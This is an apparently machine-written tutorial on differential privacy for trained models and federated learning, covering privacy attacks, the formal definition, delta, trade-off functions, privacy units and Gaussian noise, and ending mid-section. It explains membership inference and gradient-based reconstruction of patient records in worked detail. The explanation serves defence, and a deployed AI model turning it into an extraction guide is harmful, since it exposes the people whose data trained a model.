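# Differential Privacy for Trained Models and Federated Learning

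## What trained models and federated updates can reveal

A randomised computation is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any result by no more than a bounded amount. Statistical agencies use differential privacy when they publish tables, and engineers use it when they train machine-learning models on records that people would not want exposed, such as medical files or typed messages. Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with many separate holders, such as phones or hospitals, which send changes to the model instead of the data. Engineers often combine the two because federated learning alone does not limit what the finished model, or the messages sent during training, reveal about the people whose data was used.

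### Training a model, alone and in a federation

A model is a function with adjustable constants, called parameters. For example, a small model might estimate the chance that a heart patient will return to hospital within a month. It multiplies the patient's age, blood pressure and smoking status (1 or 0) each by its own weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability. The three weights and the bias are the model's parameters. A large neural network has billions of parameters arranged in layers, but engineers train it in the same way.

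Training uses a loss function, which measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Suppose the model predicts a 0.3 probability of hospital admission for a 52-year-old smoker with a blood pressure of 140, and the patient is not admitted. Under the usual loss, the gradient for the bias is the prediction minus the outcome, 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. The gradient for each weight is that difference times the input, which gives 0.3 × 52 = 15.6 for age, 0.3 × 140 = 42 for blood pressure, and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for smoking. A training step then moves every parameter a short way against its gradient, $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number the engineer picks. In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a batch of records.

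*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. In each round, a server sends the current model parameters to a random fraction of the participating devices or organisations (the clients). Each client runs ordinary training steps on its own data. For example, a hospital with 600 records that makes five passes over them in batches of 10 takes 300 steps. Each client then returns its new parameters or, equivalently, their difference from the old ones. The server averages the clients' new parameters, weighting each client by its number of records, and starts the next round from that average.

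Suppose three hospitals take part, with 600, 300 and 100 records, and the weight for age starts at 0.50. They return 0.60, 0.40 and 0.80. The server averages these in proportion to the number of records, so the new weight is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.56. The server sees all three returned values, without any random noise to protect them. In the simplest variant, which McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD, each client takes a single step on all its data, so its message is just a gradient.

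The clients in federated learning may be millions of phones, each with one owner's data, or a few organisations, each with many people's records. In both cases, the designers argued that sending updates helps protect privacy because an update never contains more information than the data it came from, usually contains much less, and can be deleted by the server after use. These points are correct, but an update can still reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues note in a footnote that when a text model has one input per word, the non-zero entries of a gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

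### Three ways to extract personal data

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record or person was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a patient's record was used also learns the diagnosis. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that an attacker only needs to be able to query the model. They trained "shadow" models, imitations whose training records they knew, and used these to build a classifier that distinguishes a model's answers on training records from its answers on other records. The attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against models that Google's commercial service had built from 10,000 shopping records, and 74% against models that Amazon's had built from the same number. It passed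 70% on hospital discharge records from Texas. Guessing scores 50% if half the tested records are members. Much of the leak comes from overfitting, where a model matches its training examples more closely than new cases from the same population.

Attribute inference means guessing an unknown trait of a person from known traits plus a model or its updates. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, give the example of a missing genotype in an otherwise known medical record. A correct guess may not be due to the model, because traits are correlated, and someone who knows a patient's ancestry and prescriptions may guess the genotype fairly well without it. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) compares guessing with and without the model and reports that earlier attacks did no better than an attacker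 without it, though attacks with access to the model's internals identified some records that guessing missed.

Data reconstruction means recovering the records themselves. For the heart patient, this takes only division. A server that receives gradient entries of 15.6, 42 and 0.3 for the weights and 0.3 for the bias divides each weight's entry by the bias's entry and gets 52, 140 and 1, the patient's age, blood pressure and smoking status. The positive sign also reveals that the patient stayed out of hospital, since prediction minus outcome is positive only in that case. *Inverting Gradients* (2020) proves that, subject to a technical condition, anyone with the gradient for one record can compute the input to a network of fully connected layers, in which every unit weighs all its inputs as the small model does.

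When an update comes from a batch, the server sees a sum over records, so the division returns only a weighted mean. But many networks use units that output zero unless their weighted total is positive, and only the records that switch such a unit on contribute to its gradient. If only one record does, the division returns that record exactly. The attacker can then subtract that record's share from the other units' gradients, which may isolate another record, and repeat the process. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) used this method to recover 94–100% of image batches of up to 128 from one update, acting as a server that only observes honest training (*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*).

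Their method needs a fully connected first layer and a client that sends a plain gradient. Modern image models are built differently. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied the common alternative attack, which adjusts a trial image until its gradient matches the observed one. They judged it unlikely to succeed on modern, performance-optimised image models, even when the batch holds one image. They did not study closed-form attacks like the division above, and they say the result may not carry over to other kinds of data. So the risk depends heavily on the network and on how much local training the client does before each message, and results on photographs give little assurance to a hospital training on a table of patient data.

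The uncertainty has had practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the providers did not extend the project. In *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data protection agency advise organisations not to assume that the updates or the resulting model are anonymous.

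### Who is in a position to attack

The server has access to the most information. In each round, it receives every chosen client's update separately, unless the clients use a cryptographic protocol such as secure aggregation, which reveals only their sum. Li and colleagues note that a gradient may reveal more than the final parameters because it is computed from a small batch of data.

Another client sees less, but it still sees the shared model in every round it joins. If the federation has only two hospitals, either one could subtract its own contribution from the new average and recover the other's parameters, provided it knows how many records each holds. With thousands of phones, the same subtraction gives only the sum of all the other phones' contributions. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) also considers the analyst who commissions the training and may compare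 the models from several runs with different settings.

The last group of potential attackers has access only to the finished model. Someone with the model installed on their phone may be able to inspect its parameters, while a customer of an online service can only send queries and read the answers. Encrypting the traffic between clients and server does not protect against either of them, because the organisation deliberately gives them access to the model.

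### Rebuilding a database from counts

Simpler remedies, such as removing names from the data or releasing only totals, can fail to protect privacy. An article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, gives the example of a statistical office that reports that two people live on a block and that their average age is 35. Either resident can use their own age to work out the other's. Adding a little error to the figures would not necessarily solve the problem.

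In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors in the counts released from a database are not enough to protect the privacy of the people in it. In their setting, each person has some known characteristics and one secret yes/no answer. The attacker asks, without naming anyone, how many people with certain characteristics answered yes, and gets a count that may be slightly wrong.

Four people, Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, have told a clinic whether they smoke. Ana, Carla and Dev do, and Ben does not. The clinic will report the number of smokers in any group, but it rounds every count down to an even number, so an answer can be off by one. A question about a single person always returns 0, whatever the truth. Questions about pairs return more:

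| Group | True count | Reported count |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Ana, Carla | 2 | 2 |
| Ana, Dev | 2 | 2 |
| Ben, Carla | 1 | 0 |
| Ben, Dev | 1 | 0 |
| Carla, Dev | 2 | 2 |

An attacker who knows only that no reported count is off by more than one starts with 16 possible lists of the four people's answers. The clinic reports 2 for each pair among Ana, Carla and Dev, so at least one person in each pair smokes, and at most one of the three is a non-smoker. It reports 0 for each pair that includes Ben, so at most one person in each of those pairs smokes. If Ben smoked, none of the other three could, but at least two of them do. Ben therefore does not smoke, and four lists remain: the true one and three that each get one person wrong. The clinic reports 2 for every larger group, which eliminates no more lists. An attacker who also knows the rounding rule can identify the true list,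 because a reported 2 for a pair then means that both smoke.

The general theorem covers a database of any size. If an attacker asks about every possible group and no answer is off by more than $E$, then any list of secret answers that fits all the reported counts to within $E$ is wrong about at most $4E$ people. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives the short proof. Suppose a list is wrong about more than $4E$ people. Then it either turns more than $2E$ true yeses into noes, or more than $2E$ true noes into yeses. For the group made up of those people, the true count and the list's count differ by more than $2E$. The attacker has asked about this group, and the true count is within $E$ of the reported answer, so the list's count must be more than $E$ away from it and the list does not fit. In a database of 1,000 people with answers off by up to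 50, the attacker gets at least 800 secrets right. The theorem gives no guarantee for the clinic's four patients, since $4E$ is 4, but rounding happened to be a poor choice of error there.

Asking about every group takes $2^n$ questions for $n$ people, which is infeasible beyond a few dozen people. Dinur and Nissim therefore gave a second attack, which asks about a number of randomly chosen groups roughly proportional to $n$ and finds a fitting list by linear programming, a standard, fast method for solving systems of inequalities. This attack needs more accurate answers, with errors well below $\sqrt{n}$, or well below 100 for a database of 10,000 people. An ordinary random sample has larger errors than this, but official statistics often have smaller ones.

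The US Census Bureau tested the idea on its own publications. Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, rebuilt individual records of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity from 34 published tables. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, an attacker can verify from published data alone that the reconstruction is perfect for every resident of 70% of census blocks, a total of 97 million people. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, had raised a serious objection to an earlier version of the work, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would attach different identities to the records. The fact that a reconstruction fits the tables is indeed no evidence by itself that it is correct, as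 the clinic's four surviving lists show. The 70% figure answers the objection for the blocks it covers, because there the attacker can check that no other solution exists. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits the Bureau's study with motivating the use of differential privacy in the 2020 census.

A training run closely resembles the setting of Dinur and Nissim's attack. A gradient, like a count, is a sum over records, and a federated run of a thousand rounds sends out a thousand versions of every parameter. As in that attack, none of these sums is phrased as a question about an individual.

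### What a person risks by contributing

Preventing reconstruction would not be enough to protect privacy. Cohen and colleagues point out that an office could delete a random half of its database and answer every question from the other half. No attacker could then reconstruct the whole database, but the office might completely expose everyone in the remaining half.

Preventing all inference about people is too strong a goal. If a study finds that a visible trait is associated with a genetic disease, anyone can draw conclusions about everybody with that trait, including people who weren't in the study. Shokri and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that any useful model reveals something about the people it is applied to. They look instead for what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else in the population.

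The privacy risk of contributing a medical file is the difference between what an attacker could learn from a training run that includes the file and from one that doesn't. Anything the attacker could learn either way is a consequence of the medical research, and refusing to contribute would not prevent it. A formal definition of privacy must bound the difference with a number that holds for every person and every attack, including attacks not yet invented.

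## The definition of differential privacy

In 2006, Dwork, McSherry and colleagues published *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, which gave a formula that limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. They called this property $\varepsilon$-indistinguishability. The name differential privacy came later and is used in the paper's journal version.

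The formula compares two databases, $x$ and $x'$, that differ in one person's entry. Such databases are neighbours. A randomised procedure $M$ computes something from the database and releases the result. It is $\varepsilon$-indistinguishable if, for every pair of neighbours and every output $t$,

$$\left|\ln \frac{\Pr[M(x)=t]}{\Pr[M(x')=t]}\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

The probabilities come only from the random choices inside $M$, so the definition makes no assumption about what people's records look like. When the output can be any real number, probability densities replace the probabilities. The limit on the logarithm keeps the ratio between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. Whoever runs the computation chooses $\varepsilon$. The ratio is at most 1.11 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and at most 2.72 when $\varepsilon$ is 1, but it can reach 22,026 when $\varepsilon$ is 10. When $\varepsilon$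 is 0, the output cannot depend on the data.

Because the condition covers every pair of neighbours, it holds even against an attacker who knows every entry but one. It also rules out every useful procedure that makes no random choices. For example, the clinic that rounded its counts down to an even number reported 0 smokers for Ana and Ben, because only Ana smokes. Had Ben smoked too, it would have reported 2. The output 2 therefore has probability 1 for one database and 0 for its neighbour, so the ratio is infinite. The same thing happens with any non-random procedure that gives different answers for some two databases. If one database is turned into the other an entry at a time, the answer must change at some step, and the databases before and after that step are neighbours.

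### Randomised response and noisy counts

Randomised response is an old survey technique for embarrassing questions, such as whether a patient smokes. Each patient flips a fair coin in private. On tails, the patient answers truthfully. On heads, the patient flips again and answers yes for heads and no for tails. A smoker says yes with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and a non-smoker with probability 1/4. The ratio of the smoker's probability to the non-smoker's is 3 for a yes and 1/3 for a no, so the procedure satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, about 1.10.

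The clinic can still estimate how many patients smoke. If a share $p$ of the patients smoke, the expected share of yes answers is $1/4 + p/2$, so the clinic estimates $p$ by doubling the observed share and subtracting 1/2. With 400 yes answers from 1,000 patients, it estimates that 30% smoke, or 300 people. The coin flips give this estimate a standard deviation of about 27 people.

If the patients trust the clinic with their true answers, it can release a much more accurate count by adding noise only to the total. Dwork and colleagues draw the noise from the Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$, whose density at $y$ is $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|y|}$. Changing one person's answer moves the true count by at most 1, so the distance from any output $t$ to the true count changes by at most 1, and the density at $t$ changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$.

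In the clinic with three smokers, suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and Ana's entry changes to non-smoker, which lowers the count to 2. An output of 2.4 is 0.6 from 3 and 0.4 from 2, so the ratio is $e^{-0.6}/e^{-0.4}$, or 0.82. Outputs of 3 and 50 both give a ratio of 2.72, so 50 is no stronger evidence about Ana than 3 is, even though it is extremely unlikely with either count.

The noise exceeds 3 in either direction with probability $e^{-3}$, about 5%, however many patients there are. Noise that large would make the count useless for four patients but would hardly matter for a thousand. At $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.3 people, compared with 27 for randomised response on a thousand patients with the same guarantee.

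### Why a small average difference is not enough

Cryptographers usually compare two random procedures by their statistical difference, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to the same set of outputs. Dwork and colleagues rejected this measure with a counterexample. Suppose a clinic picks one of its 10,000 patients at random and publishes that patient's number and record. Replacing one patient's record affects the output only when the clinic picks that patient, so the statistical difference between neighbours is just 1/10,000, even though every output reveals a patient's record. This procedure fails the ratio test, because the output "patient 17, smoker" has probability 1/10,000 if patient 17 smokes and probability 0 if not.

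A limit much stricter than 1/10,000 would make the results useless. Any two databases of $n$ people are at most $n$ single changes apart. If each change shifts the output distribution by much less than $1/n$, all $n$ changes together shift it by much less than 1, and a clinic where nobody smokes would release nearly the same results as one where everybody does. Any useful procedure must therefore allow differences of roughly $1/n$ between neighbours, but a limit of that size on the statistical difference also allows the clinic to publish a random record.

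### What delta permits

Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, added a second parameter, delta. They called the weaker property $\delta$-approximate $\varepsilon$-indistinguishability. Researchers now call it $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy. For all neighbours $x$ and $x'$ and every set $S$ of outputs, it requires

$$\Pr[M(x) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x') \in S] + \delta .$$

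The small allowance $\delta$ was added so that the definition would include noise from the Gaussian (normal) distribution, which produces very large errors less often than Laplace noise does. Far from the true value, the ratio of two shifted Gaussian densities grows without limit, so no finite $\varepsilon$ covers every output. The $\delta$ term allows the $\varepsilon$ bound to fail on these rare outputs.

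With $\delta$ at 0, it makes no difference whether the condition applies to single outputs or to sets. With $\delta$ above 0, a condition on single outputs would guarantee almost no privacy. A clinic could publish its whole database followed by a random 40-digit number, and it would meet the condition because each exact output would have probability $10^{-40}$, well within any plausible $\delta$. But the set of all outputs that begin with the true database has probability 1 for that database and 0 for its neighbour, so the clinic's method violates the condition on sets.

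The allowance $\delta$ still admits terrible procedures. Publishing one random record out of $n$ satisfies the new definition with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/n$. Publishing each person's record independently with probability $\delta$ also satisfies it. With a million people and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this second procedure would expose ten of them on average. Setting $\delta = 1/n$ leaves a 63% chance that at least one record is published, and $\delta = 1/(100n)$ reduces this to 1%. Publishing the entire database with probability $\delta$, and otherwise nothing, satisfies the definition too. This is why $\delta$ must be far below $1/n$. For the state-level data of the 2020 US census, $\delta$ was $10^{-10}$, about a thirtieth of $1/n$ for the country's population.

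Gaussian noise does not expose people in this all-or-nothing way, and $\delta$ alone does not show which kind of procedure is in use. It measures how far the probability of a set of outputs can go above the limit that $\varepsilon$ sets. According to *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), people often misinterpret the parameter. It is not the probability that the output's ratio exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$, because the ratio may slightly exceed that limit very often. For example, randomised response whose answer matches the truth 75% of the time satisfies the definition for $\varepsilon = 1$ with $\delta = 0.75 - 2.718 \times 0.25$, or about 0.07. Yet the ratio is 3, which exceeds $e$, every time the answer matches the truth.

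### Adding, removing or replacing a record

The 2006 definition treats two databases as neighbours if they are the same size and differ in the value of one entry. Most software for private training treats two datasets as neighbours if they are identical except that one has a single extra record. This add/remove version limits what an attacker can learn about whether a person took part, while the replacement version limits what an attacker who already knows that the person took part can learn about the contents of their record. Randomised response needs the replacement version if the clinic publishes the list of answers, because the length of the list shows how many people answered.

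Replacing a record amounts to removing it and then adding another, so an add/remove guarantee implies a weaker replacement guarantee. Let $x$ contain Ana's true record, $y$ no record of Ana, and $x'$ a false one. Applying the definition twice gives

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\left(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x')\in S] + \delta\right) + \delta = e^{2\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x')\in S] + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

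An add/remove guarantee with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ therefore becomes a replacement guarantee with $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 3.7 \times 10^{-5}$. For some computations, this conversion overstates the privacy loss. For example, removing a smoker and replacing a smoker with a non-smoker both lower the count of smokers by 1, so the same noise gives the same $\varepsilon$ under either definition.

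The choice between add/remove and replacement matters more for gradients, because they have a direction. Private training limits each record's gradient to a maximum length $C$. Removing a record moves the sum of gradients by at most $C$, but replacing it with one whose gradient points the opposite way can move the sum by up to $2C$. *Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) built pairs of records with opposing gradients and trained many models with one record or the other. In the worst case constructed, telling the two groups of models apart was easier than the add/remove $\varepsilon$ would allow, and about as easy as the replacement $\varepsilon$ allows. Someone who wants to protect a diagnosis will overestimate the protection if they rely on an add/remove $\varepsilon$ reported by the software.

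### What an attacker can conclude

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain patient's record was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies these odds by the probability of that model if the record was present, divided by its probability if the record was absent. When $\delta = 0$, that ratio is between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the odds can rise to at most 2.718 to 99, so the attacker's 1% can rise to at most 2.7% or fall to no less than 0.37%. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives the upper limit for any starting probability $\lambda$ as $\sigma\left(\varepsilon + \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts log-odds to a probability.

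The same reasoning applies to the contents of a record if neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. Dwork and colleagues prove that if an attacker already knows every entry but one, seeing the output changes the probability of a yes to any yes/no question about the missing entry by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, relative to what the attacker could infer from the other entries alone.

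A positive $\delta$ weakens this reading. If the clinic publishes one random record, the release satisfies the definition with a tiny $\delta$, but this doesn't protect the person whose record is published. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) gives a limit on the attacker's certainty that also depends on how likely the observed outputs are. Suppose the prior odds are even, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. If the person is present, and a set of outputs occurs 10% of the time, the attacker's certainty on seeing it can reach 73%, the same as with no $\delta$. The limit rises to 84% for a set that occurs twice in 100,000 runs, and to 100% for one that occurs once in 100,000.

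The chance of guessing correctly, averaged over all outputs, has a limit that barely depends on $\delta$. Suppose the record is equally likely to be present or absent. Let $a$ be the attacker's chance of being right when it is present and $b$ the chance of being right when it is absent. The definition, applied to the outputs on which the attacker guesses "present", gives $a \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-b) + \delta$. Applied to the outputs on which the attacker guesses "absent", it gives $b \le e^{\varepsilon}(1-a) + \delta$. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

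$$\frac{a+b}{2} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}+\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} .$$

The left side is the attacker's accuracy. With randomised response, an attacker who takes each answer at face value is right 75% of the time, which is exactly the limit the formula gives for $\varepsilon = \ln 3$. The table shows both limits for $\delta = 0$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest ratio | A 1% belief rises to at most | Best accuracy from even odds |
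|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 16.9% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 148 | 60.0% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.995% |

These are limits on the best possible attack, and real attacks may be far less successful. The last row still matters in practice. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports that ε values just under 10 are a common rule of thumb in deep learning, and at that level the formula guarantees almost nothing.

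### The trade-off function

Accuracy counts false positives (non-members identified as members) and false negatives (members the attack misses) equally, but an attacker may not. A blackmailer who wants to name patients with confidence needs few false positives but can tolerate many false negatives. *That which we call private* (2019) uses a form of the definition in which an attack with false positive rate $\alpha$ detects at most a share $e^{\varepsilon}\alpha + \delta$ of the members. At $\varepsilon = 1$, with $\delta$ near 0, an attack that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can find at most about 2.7% of members.

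Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define the trade-off function as the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach at each false positive rate. Higher values mean better privacy. If the output carried no information about the person, the function would be $1-\alpha$, because a random guess that flags 1% of non-members also misses 99% of members. A procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private exactly when its trade-off function, for every pair of neighbours, is nowhere lower than

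$$f_{\varepsilon,\delta}(\alpha) = \max\left\{0,\; 1-\delta-e^{\varepsilon}\alpha,\; e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\alpha)\right\} .$$

The second term is the limit on detection just described, and the third is the same limit with the two databases swapped. For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$ the curve consists of two straight lines. It starts at a false negative rate of 1 and falls steeply until both error rates are 26.9%, which corresponds to the 73.1% accuracy in the table. After that it falls more slowly.

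At $\varepsilon = 5$, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can identify up to 15% of members, and one with a rate of 1% can identify up to 99%. The guarantee is therefore fairly strong against an attacker who needs a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower, but it gives almost no protection against one who can tolerate 1%.

A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ rarely describes a procedure completely. A procedure usually satisfies many pairs at once, with a smaller $\delta$ going with a larger $\varepsilon$, and each pair gives its own two-line curve. Dong and colleagues prove that the complete collection of pairs contains the same information as the trade-off function. Reporting only one pair can therefore lose a lot of information. The 2020 census figures have an $\varepsilon$ of 10.6 at the $\delta$ of $10^{-10}$ mentioned above. Based on that pair alone, the worst-case increase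 in an attacker's success rate at guessing an unknown trait is more than 99 percentage points. Kulynych and colleagues used the trade-off function and found a worst case of 52 points.

### Why later computation cannot weaken the guarantee

Once a procedure has released its output, no further computation can weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation does not use the original data again. This property is called post-processing, and the proof is short. Let $g$ be any function that someone applies to the output of $M$, and let $S$ be any set of results. Let $T$ be the set of outputs that $g$ maps into $S$. Then

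$$\Pr[g(M(x))\in S] = \Pr[M(x)\in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(x')\in T]+\delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[g(M(x'))\in S]+\delta .$$

If $g$ makes random choices of its own, the inequality holds for each possible outcome of those choices, so it also holds on average.

A clinic may therefore round a noisy count of 2.4 to 2, or change a count of −0.7 to 0. If the parameters of a trained model satisfy the definition, so do all the predictions made with them. The function $g$ can also be any attack, even one that combines the model with a leaked pharmacy database, so the definition covers attacks not yet invented. But the proof does not hold if $g$ uses the data again. If the clinic checked the noisy count against the true one and corrected large errors, the result would no longer be private.

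A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell gives a converse. If one pair of output distributions is at least as hard to tell apart as another at every false positive rate, then some randomised computation turns the easier pair into the harder one. Dong and colleagues use the theorem to argue that the trade-off function is the most informative way to measure privacy, because it ranks procedures exactly as post-processing does, while a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ does not.

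### Groups of records

The definition covers a change to one entry, but a person or a hospital may supply many. If two databases differ in $k$ entries, changing one entry at a time turns one database into the other in $k$ steps. When $\delta = 0$, each step changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so all $k$ steps change it by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. A procedure that is $\varepsilon$-differentially private for single entries is therefore $k\varepsilon$-differentially private for groups of $k$ entries.

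If a training run has a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 1, a federated client with 200 records is guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 200$ as a whole. The ratio of output probabilities with and without the client could then be as large as $e^{200}$, a number with 87 digits. In the noisy count of smokers, a client whose 200 records all belong to smokers raises the count by 200, while noise of scale 1 exceeds 10 in either direction less than once in 20,000 releases. Anyone who knows the total for the other clients can almost certainly tell from the noisy count whether this one took part. Protecting the whole client at $\varepsilon = 1$ would require noise of scale 200.

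A positive $\delta$ grows even faster with group size. For a group of $k$ records it becomes $\delta(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon})$, which for $k = 2$ gives the factor $1+e^{\varepsilon}$ for replacing a record. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a group of ten records has an $\varepsilon$ of 10 and a $\delta$ of 0.13. For 200 records the formula gives a $\delta$ far above 1, which guarantees nothing.

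### Choosing the privacy unit

Engineers avoid this loss by setting the noise for larger units from the start. The privacy unit is the data that may differ between neighbouring datasets. A record-level guarantee hides one record. A client-level guarantee, which many papers call user-level, hides all of one client's data. Kulynych and colleagues write that adding, removing or replacing a unit must cover all data containing information about that unit. An $\varepsilon$ without a stated unit is close to meaningless, since the same training run may have a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 1 and a client-level $\varepsilon$ of 200.

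According to O'Reilly's *Eyes on the Privacy Unit*, a book chapter for practitioners, the privacy units in real deployments may not correspond to individuals. When each client is a phone with one owner, client-level privacy comes close to protecting the person, but someone who also types on a tablet counts as two clients, so their guarantee has twice the $\varepsilon$. Record-level privacy on the same phones might hide one message but still reveal a habit that appears in thousands of messages.

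In a federation of hospitals, a patient with twelve admissions has twelve records, so a record-level $\varepsilon$ of 1 gives that patient an $\varepsilon$ of 12. Client-level privacy protects every patient, but only by hiding the entire hospital. In the earlier federation of three hospitals, the finished model would have to look much the same with or without the 600 records of the largest one, which leaves little room to learn from them. Such a federation needs an intermediate unit of privacy, all the records of one patient, and the hospitals must be able to tell which records belong to the same person.

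## Gaussian noise for a single release

The count of smokers is a single number, and one patient can change it by at most 1. A training step releases a number for every parameter of the model, and one patient's record can change all of them. The amount of noise needed to hide that record depends on how the engineer measures the total change.

### Two measures of sensitivity

Sensitivity is the most that a released quantity can change between neighbouring datasets. For a list of numbers, Dwork and colleagues add up the absolute changes, which gives the L1 sensitivity. The L2 sensitivity uses the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one record can change one weight by up to 3 and another by up to 4, the L1 sensitivity is 7 and the L2 sensitivity is 5.

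Both sensitivities are maximums over every possible pair of neighbours, regardless of the actual data. A count has an obvious limit, but for other quantities someone has to impose one. In *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, Balle and Wang (2018) mapped taxi pick-ups and drop-offs in Manhattan and assumed that no driver makes more than five trips in an hour, which gave the map a sensitivity of 5. Private training limits the length of each record's gradient, a step called clipping.

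The Laplace noise added to each number in the list must have a scale equal to the L1 sensitivity divided by $\varepsilon$. The density ratios of the numbers multiply, so their logarithms add, and the sum must stay within $\varepsilon$. This works well for a table that counts patients by age group, because replacing one patient can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, so the L1 sensitivity is 2 however many groups there are.

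Laplace noise works badly when one record can change every released number slightly. Balle and Wang consider the average of $n$ records, each a list of $d$ numbers that vary within a range of width 1. Replacing one record can move the average by $d/n$ in L1 norm but only by $\sqrt{d}/n$ in L2 norm. With 100,000 records of a million numbers each, these distances are 10 and 0.01. At $\varepsilon = 1$, Laplace noise would have a standard deviation of 14 on each number, far larger than the range of the values. Gaussian noise with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ needs a standard deviation of only 0.037.

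The amount of Gaussian noise needed depends on the L2 sensitivity because the noise is equally strong in every direction. The Gaussian mechanism adds an independent normal draw with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number, and the joint density of these draws depends only on the Euclidean length of the noise vector. An attacker comparing two neighbouring datasets can therefore rotate the axes until the whole difference between their noiseless outputs lies along one axis. Along every other axis, the output has the same distribution for both datasets, so it does not help the attacker tell them apart. That leaves one noisy number whose mean differs between the datasets by at most the L2 sensitivity.

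For short lists of numbers, Laplace noise is often better. On a single count at $\varepsilon = 1$, it has a standard deviation of 1.4, compared with 3.7 for Gaussian noise. If one record can change every number by the same amount, Gaussian noise has the smaller standard deviation once the list reaches about seven numbers. *Mind the Gap* (Liu, Selvi and Wiesemann, 2026) proposes another kind of noise for single numbers at moderate and large $\varepsilon$, using mixtures of normal distributions with different centres.

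### The privacy loss as a random quantity

The privacy loss of an output $y$ is the logarithm of the ratio that the definition limits:

$$L(y) = \ln \frac{p_{M(x)}(y)}{p_{M(x')}(y)} ,$$

where $p$ is the probability density of the output. The output is random, so the loss is random too. With Laplace noise at $\varepsilon = 1$, the loss is never above 1. Gaussian noise behaves differently. Suppose the true count of smokers is 3, the count in the neighbouring dataset is 2, and $\sigma = 2$. The loss at output $t$ is then

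$$\frac{(t-2)^2-(t-3)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2t-5}{8} .$$

The loss rises linearly with the output. It is 0.125 for an output of 3, 1.9 for an output of 10, and 11.9 for an output of 50. Because the output is normally distributed, the loss is too.

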